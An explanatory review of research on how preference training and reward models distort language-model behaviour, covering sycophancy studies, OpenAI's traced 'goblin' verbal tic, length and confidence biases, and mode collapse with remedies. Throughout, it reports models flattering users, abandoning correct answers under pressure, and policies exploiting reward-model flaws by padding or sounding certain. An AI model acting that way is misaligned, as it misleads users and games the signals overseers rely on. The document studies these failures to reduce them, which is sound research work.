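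The team tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. This may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues saw mixed effects.

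The formula also suggests a remedy. When the user is wrong and m_agree is larger than m_correct, the developer subtracts

λ = β log(m_agree / m_correct)

from the reward of every agreeable answer. This divides m_agree by exactly the factor needed to return the odds to their starting value. In the example with β = 0.1, a penalty of about 0.08 is enough. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the policy less, in KL divergence, than any other way of preventing the increase. They did not train a model with it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The penalty requires a program that can recognise agreement and knows when the user is wrong, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes as well.

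### Sycophancy that was there before

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table shows sycophancy scores, in per cent, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and in the finished model.

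| Test | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Validating users in personal matters | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, came during reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which uses no human preferences.

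Human approval could still have influenced training indirectly, because many of the supervised fine-tuning examples came from leading commercial models, which had been through preference training. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that different types of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Base models already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave it more weight when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version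 gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. This tendency had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in Olmo 2.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that base models often dropped correct answers under pressure, which seems to conflict with Yao's findings, but the two studies applied different kinds of pressure. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with justifications or citations, whereas Yao's objection gave no reason.

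Neither study rules out the April update as a cause of the flattery. Earlier training may explain why GPT-4o was already agreeable, but not why one version flattered users so much more than the last. OpenAI says each of these updates involved new post-training, so that is the natural place to look for the cause of the increase.

### Current models and attempts to improve them

Sycophancy remained common after the rollback. SycEval, a Stanford benchmark from 2025, found it in 58% of cases across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, counting changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as from right to wrong. Another Stanford team compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for personal advice. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that people endorsed the user's behaviour 39% of the time and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In experiments with 2,405 participants,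 those who talked to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet trusted the model more. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский) describes a Stanford retest of known weaknesses, which found that almost half disappear within an average of 16 months but that sycophancy was one of three that had become worse in newer models.

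In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) perhaps best explain how an A/B test could favour the wrong model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. With no special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, and answered 59.6% of factual questions correctly after repeated challenges. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement raised the share of correct answers to 81.9% and left the model's general knowledge almost unchanged.

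But people liked the more accurate version less. In a study in which 200 participants discussed policy questions with one version or another, the more accurate version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The accuracy tests used separate questions, so the participants were not knowingly choosing falsehoods. They may have disliked the blunter tone more than the disagreement. Versions instructed to be more sycophantic were rated no higher than the default, so flattery may increase approval only up to a point.

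There is also more reason to suspect memory than OpenAI's cautious wording suggested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A long, impersonal analytical text slightly reduced agreement, so the length of the added text did not explain the increase.

Training can reduce sycophancy. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind did this by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. But replacing human judges with AI judges is not enough by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on AI-scored rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy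 and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than when the rubrics played down the same values. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and when they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

Measuring the improvement is also difficult. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that models' measured sycophancy depends substantially on whether the user's view is worded as a question or an assertion, and that researchers often use AI judges without checking their judgments against people's. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's claim moves it by more than its initial lead for that answer. If the claim moves the model by 3 in log-odds, an answer with a lead of 2 changes, but one with a lead of 5 stays the same. Post-training made the leads about two to twenty times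 as large, so a model can change its answers less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the same concern, that training against sycophancy could teach a model to ignore users who are right. No model that Yao and colleagues tested could hold firm against a bare objection, trust credible sources over discredited ones, and also yield more readily when it had been unsure at first. Each ability appeared in at least one model, so the three are probably compatible.

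## How a reward for playful style spread the word “goblin”

In late 2025 OpenAI noticed that its models were putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality. Goblins are far less harmful than the flattery in the GPT-4o update but much easier to count, so OpenAI could track them across prompts and successive models.

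### How OpenAI traced the habit

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming at the time, perhaps because both words were still rare.

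GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, and this time the staff found a pattern. Most of the goblins appeared in conversations with users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy supplied 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

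(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all other responses. The prompt could explain part of this difference, since goblins suit playful writing, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21 (16 of 21). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because 21 coin tosses give 16 or more heads only 1.3% of the time.

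It is less certain that the word itself earned the reward. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and those may have earned the reward. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such test.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

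The habit persisted in ChatGPT after these changes. On 5 May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) listed eight examples from one long conversation about a presentation, including "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". This is only one conversation, and the model may have been repeating itself, since one of the later examples referred to an earlier one.

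### How the word spread to other prompts

OpenAI applied the style reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. This can happen because the same network weights produce the answers to every prompt. If training multiplied the odds of a goblin appearing by ten everywhere, a rate of 1% in Nerdy answers would become about 9%, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 elsewhere would become about 1 in 1,000.

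A KL penalty would do little to stop this spread. Raising the chance that an answer contains "goblin" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds only about 0.0014 nats of divergence. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty would lower the reward by about 0.00014 per answer. Almost nothing in the reward would teach the model to use the word only with Nerdy users.

The word spread less evenly in the released models. An OpenAI chart in PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* shows that mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional. The word apparently spread most to styles resembling the one OpenAI had rewarded. OpenAI does not explain why the default personality changed so much less than the training measurements would suggest.

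The habit also passed from one model to the next through fine-tuning data. Some answers written during reinforcement learning later became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained to imitate them learned the word along with everything else. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

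The reward makes the word "goblin" more common in the model's answers, and fine-tuning on those answers gives the next model a higher starting rate. Fine-tuning alone would not cause the increase, because a model that perfectly copied a representative sample of its own answers would use the word exactly as often as before. Removing the reward was not enough to end the habit, since a model could still learn it from the old examples.

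### What the case can show about human feedback

OpenAI does not say how the style reward was produced. It may have come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons, or from an AI judge that scored answers against a description of the personality. In the second case, possibly no annotator ever preferred an answer because it mentioned a goblin. OpenAI also does not report a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward, but its evidence for a particular cause is still much stronger than in the GPT-4o case.

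The spread of "goblin" is therefore good evidence that a reward for style can score one superficial feature of that style too highly, and that the resulting habit can spread well beyond the prompts where the reward applies. This case doesn't establish whether human feedback caused the error or whether a different kind of judge would have avoided it.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines whether people like the words that post-training makes more common. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts, and the post-trained version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the base model did. They then generated hundreds of versions of each of 50 other abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that post-training had made more common, and the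 other contained few. Participants, mostly from Africa, preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time across 4,039 ratings.

This preference is statistically significant but tiny. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a reward gap of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. If the reference model produces each version half the time, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 produces the favoured one 72% of the time. Human feedback could thus turn a barely detectable preference into an obvious one. But the paired abstracts differed in more than those words, so participants may have been responding to something else. The two Llama models differed in supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, and Juzek and Ward did not test the stages separately.

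### Length, formatting and confidence

Researchers have measured length more thoroughly than any other surface bias. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 (a token is a word or part of one). The team sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained, and the other 98% came from writing longer answers. On a set of technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit, 53% of the gain remained.

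Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy rewarded only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred its answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the full reward model. When the team drew eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, the win rate was only 48%, although these answers were longer than those of the length-only policy. This suggests the judges were not just favouring longer answers. The team suggests that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptively to reach its target.

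The team tried to remove the bias from the data by balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is hardly better than guessing.

Some newer reward models are instead biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. The team then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. The oldest model did no better than chance on the original pairs but usually chose the correct answers once they were expanded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for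 length, became more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

All five models also gave higher scores to answers that sounded confident. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Even wrong answers scored higher when stated plainly than when hedged. A policy trained on these scores would get higher rewards by sounding certain, whether or not it was right.

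Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of how people and models judge formatting, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time, such as a list or technical jargon. A second rewrite then removed the feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites and any side effects of rewriting would largely cancel out. Reward models, AI judges and three people chose between the answers in each pair.

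The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. In a sample of their training data, annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. The models seem to have strengthened a moderate human preference, though the two figures come from different answers. People in the experiment usually liked the structured versions too, and the reward models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time. The models erred more on jargon and vague claims, where they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

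Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on additional pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. Across all five features, the share of pairs on which the models contradicted the majority of people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### Correcting the reward for length

The simplest correction for length subtracts a penalty from the reward, giving R − λℓ, where R is the original reward, ℓ is the answer's length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, point out that a policy can then earn reward by being brief, even if the answer is bad. They instead use

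corrected reward = R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers drawn for the same prompt. R lies between 0 and 1, and the team set α to 0.33. Because the formula compares each answer with others to the same question, hard questions can still have long answers.

Suppose the average length is 1,000 tokens and the policy shortens an answer from 1,500 tokens to 100 without changing R. The corrected reward rises by 0.27 if R is 0.9, but by only 0.03 if R is 0.1. With a subtractive penalty of 0.3 per 1,000 tokens, the reward would rise by 0.42 in both cases, so a policy that couldn't find a good answer could still increase its reward by writing a shorter bad one.

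The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, trained with the same reward model with and without the correction.

| Training | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Uncorrected reward | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Length-corrected reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

The correction removed nearly all the growth in length and slightly improved the scores. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect with verifiable rewards, so long answers are not peculiar to human feedback. On a set of mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 without making them more accurate. With the correction, the answers averaged 1,764 tokens and accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.0%.

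Benchmark scores and token counts can fail to show other changes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a subtractive length penalty and the same reward model that Li's team had used. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. But accuracy on factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A plausible reason is that hedging takes up words and reward models give it lower scores anyway, so it is among the first things the model cuts.

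A penalty on the word "goblin" would probably have had the same weakness, because if the reward for playfulness had stayed in place, the policy could have used the word "raccoon" more often instead.

An alternative is to correct the reward model's internal activity. Fein and colleagues averaged this activity over long correct answers and over short correct ones, then removed the difference between the averages before the model computed its score. With best-of-64 sampling on mathematics questions, this almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward and raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach did not work for sycophancy, because it reduced the reward for agreeing with users even when they were right.

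Lamparth and colleagues argue that scoring a fixed set of existing answers is not enough to judge any correction. They prove that a corrected reward can get identical results on such a set and still improve one policy while making another worse, depending on the starting model. They also retested an earlier length correction on five reward models. It reduced the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-n sampling compares, the four newer models' corrected rewards tended to be higher for shorter answers.

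They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting biases reported enough to show that a correction removed one bias without strengthening another.

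## Why preference training favours typical answers

The goblins and the padded answers came from rewards that overrated some feature, but preference training can make a model's answers less varied even when the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. Training turns small majorities in people's preferences into near-certainties in the model's answers. Annotators also tend to like familiar text, and if a rare answer and a common one earn the same reward, the objective leaves the rare one just as unlikely relative to the common one as before. The size of each effect can be worked out from the formula for the ideal policy, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β).

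### Small majorities become near-certainties

On the career prompt, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 turned the annotators' 60/40 preference into about 98/2. More generally, if a share p of annotators prefers answer A to answer B, then

odds of A after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. In one example, 51% prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the majority's answer. With a KL penalty of weight β, and both answers equally likely at the start, the best policy gives the majority's answer 60% of the time when β = 0.1 and 98% when β = 0.01.

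Raising β to 1 reproduces the annotators' split only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. If it gives answer A 90% of the time but 60% of annotators prefer B, training with β = 1 reduces the odds of A from 9:1 to 6:1, so the policy still gives A 86% of the time. A perfect reward model would not help, because the imbalance comes from the reference model through the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues add that stopping training early cannot fully remove the bias, since the optimal policy under the training objective is itself biased.

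Preference matching, a proposed remedy, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible answers. The policy then maximises the average of r − log π. This is the usual objective with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every answer equal probability, so the solution is π* ∝ exp(r). For two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry probability, so a 60/40 preference produces a 60/40 policy.

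However, the reference model also keeps the text coherent, and an entropy bonus alone would reward nonsense for being different. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only among answers that resemble natural language. They measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. More than half of the divergence remained in both cases.

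Matching the split in people's preferences is most useful when a decision depends on that split. Xiao and colleagues point out that a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish needs to know how many of its customers prefer each.

A dominant view would matter less if users could easily get another by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether they still can after one-sided training. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one, and trained models towards one side of six such cultural divides. The trained side became dominant even on topics left out of the training data. The models also got worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to, and with RLHF and DPO this decline was larger when the KL penalty was weaker.

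Most of the time, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Fine-tuning them only to identify the matching answers restored much of the lost ability and left their default views mostly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning caused the same loss, so the problem is not unique to preference training. The experiment also pushed each model hard in a single direction. Ordinary post-training has many goals, so it probably does this less consistently.

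### Annotators prefer familiar text

Amplification explains why training favours whatever the majority likes, but not why the majority would so often like the most typical answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators prefer text that is familiar and easy to read, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and more readily believe statements that are easy to process.

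To measure it, they had to separate typicality from correctness. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness, and selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Their measure of typicality was the average log-probability per token that a large base model gives to an answer. They then estimated α in

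log-odds that answer 1 is rated more helpful = α × (typicality of answer 1 − typicality of answer 2)

The estimate was 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of 0.07. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one got the higher rating about 59% of the time. In four other preference datasets, smaller base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. These comparisons did not control for correctness, and GPT-4, rather than people, labelled one of the datasets.

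Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one. Annotators also often favour longer answers, which may have a higher average probability per token because later words are easier to predict from what came before. The estimate of α therefore probably includes the effects of clarity and length as well as a preference for familiar text.

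Zhang and colleagues then worked out what such a bias would do in training. They wrote the reward as the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for typicality, r = r_true + α log π_ref. Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

π* ∝ π_ref · exp((r_true + α log π_ref)/β) = π_ref^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true/β)

because exp((α/β) log π_ref) is the same as π_ref^(α/β). Among equally good answers the last factor is constant, so training raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. A 60/40 split becomes 1.5⁶ to 1, or about 92/8. Four equally good answers with starting probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% end up at 84%, 15%, 1.3% and 0.02%.

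The measured α can't be put directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the power becomes 1 + α/(100β). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is only 1.057, which moves a 60/40 split to 61/39. With β = 0.001, the power is 6.7 and the effect is large again. The study is good evidence that typicality bias exists, but it doesn't establish how much of the narrowing in long answers the bias causes.

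### When the best policy has one dominant answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a policy would look like if training worked perfectly. For any two answers, the formula for the ideal policy gives

log(π*₁ / π*₂) = log(π_ref,1 / π_ref,2) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

One answer dominates when the right-hand side is large for every comparison between it and an alternative. If two answers start out equally likely, the higher-reward answer gets 99% of the probability once its reward lead reaches β ln 99, or about 4.6β. This lead is about 0.46 when β = 0.1 but only 0.0046 when β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. With β = 0.001, a lead of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other, a difference that no reward model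 is accurate enough to justify.

If the better answer is also the rarer one, the ideal policy favours it only when β is small enough. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The ideal policy makes the two equally likely when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and favours the common answer at any higher value.

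If two answers have equal rewards, the last term in the equation disappears, and the penalty strength β has no effect on the ratio between them. Two correct solutions that the reference model produces in a ratio of 19 to 1 stay in that ratio. Equal rewards are common when rewards are verifiable, because every correct answer usually gets a reward of 1. Training then makes correct answers more common, but the rare solution's share of them does not grow.

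The table gives the favoured answer's share in the ideal policy when there are two possible answers.

| Reason one answer is favoured | Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators prefer it | 50% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Equal quality, but typicality bias with α = 0.5 | 60% | 65% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Equal rewards, but the reference model favours it | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

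GX-Chen and colleagues found that training with equal rewards often reduces variety, although by this arithmetic it should preserve it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. They repeated the training at several values of β, and in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. If the original model had favoured 1 by three to one, the ideal policy would still have picked 2 a quarter of the time.

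Unless the original model almost never picked 2, some of the collapse must have come from the training process, probably because the model learns from the answers it produces. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, each answer is reinforced in proportion to how often the model gives it. So while some of the answers are still wrong, the more common correct answer gains probability faster than the rarer one.

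*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a force that opposes mode collapse and needs careful tuning to hold it back. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict the analysis above, concluding that the penalty prevents collapse because the ideal policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. The proof is correct, but the 2026 paper's description is more useful, because the theorem holds even when an answer has a probability of 10⁻⁴³, and no user would ever see that answer.

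### Models can describe distributions they cannot sample from

A model may retain information about rare answers that it no longer produces. Jang, Kim and Lee tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026). They told the model to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to state the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

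The model did no better when the researchers specified no distribution. When prompted for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Raising the temperature, which makes next-token probabilities more even, could not have solved the problem. On some tasks the leading answer's log-probability was 14 nats higher than the runner-up's. Restoring a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

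Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets match perfectly and 1 when they do not overlap. Average errors were 0.43 to 0.52 for eight prompts for one answer per call, including some with step-by-step sampling instructions, and 0.03 for the two prompts for the whole distribution.

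That second result is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt had already stated the distribution and the model only had to report it. A test on 100 American opinion-survey questions was harder. Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents usually ask the model to answer as an imaginary person they describe, and repeat this for many people. This method gave an error of 0.46. Jang and colleagues also repeated combinations of person and question 50 times each, and 57% of these produced the same answer every time. Asking once for the distribution of the public's answers reduced the error to 0.22. The model had far more information about the range of opinion than its individual answers showed, though an error of 0.22 is still large.

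This failure can occur without training on human preferences. The base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 were already unreliable, with average errors of about 0.2 across five sampling tasks, but the instruction-tuned versions were worse, with errors of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 respectively. Mistral publicly describes supervised fine-tuning of its model but does not mention RLHF. Extra training on code, without instructions, did not make Qwen2.5 worse at sampling.

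### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, uses this surviving knowledge. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but the most typical response to this request is a list of different jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities also brings the list closer to the range of answers the base model learned.

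In one example, the model had to write stories beginning "Without a goodbye". When asked for one story at a time, it wrote three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote separate stories about an email from a childhood friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

On poems, stories and jokes, the method's outputs scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on an automatic measure of diversity as outputs from ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different the two outputs in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

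| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list accounts for more than nine tenths of the improvement for jokes, but almost all of the improvement for stories comes from adding the probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on whether Verbalized Sampling needs to ask for probabilities. It compares the method with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many valid ones. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers after the plain request and 78% after the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 89%.

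Much of this difference comes from where the instruction appears. The original prompt puts the instruction in the system prompt, and GPT-4o's coverage was only 76% when the plain request was there too. When both instructions were in the same place, asking for probabilities helped the Llama model slightly, but it reduced GPT-4o's coverage from 93% to 87% when both were in the user's message. These questions had short factual answers, so the test is weak evidence about stories, where asking for probabilities helped most.

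Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, Zhang and colleagues found that both kinds of list lowered quality, but less so in larger models. In the larger models, variants in which the model reasoned first or produced its lists over several turns improved quality. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. When the user wants only one answer, the method takes more time and computing power because the model still has to write five.

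More varied text can also be more useful for training. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method, then fine-tuned smaller models on each set. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

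### Training for variety

Prompting doesn't change the policy, and most users will never ask for five answers with probabilities, so several methods try to preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes some of them. DivPO selects training examples to keep good but rare answers. A method by Chung and colleagues gives unusual answers more weight in the training objective, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. All three counteract typicality bias by making the reward for a good but unusual answer higher than it would otherwise be. They also need a measure of how unusual an answer is, which a policy could learn to satisfy with superficial changes.

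GX-Chen and colleagues' method, called MARA, needs no separate measure of variety. It leaves the rewards of poor answers alone. For an answer y whose reward exceeds a threshold, it substitutes

new reward = R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

where z is the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy makes π_ref(y) cancel, so every good answer gets the same probability. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues' formula, MARA sets α to −β among the good answers, which makes the power 1 + α/β equal to zero.

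On the task of choosing 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and were still as accurate as ordinary runs. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real chat prompts. In the table, GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the quality scores come from a reward model that was not used in training. The last column counts answers that differ in substance.

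| Training | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, KL measured in the other direction | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

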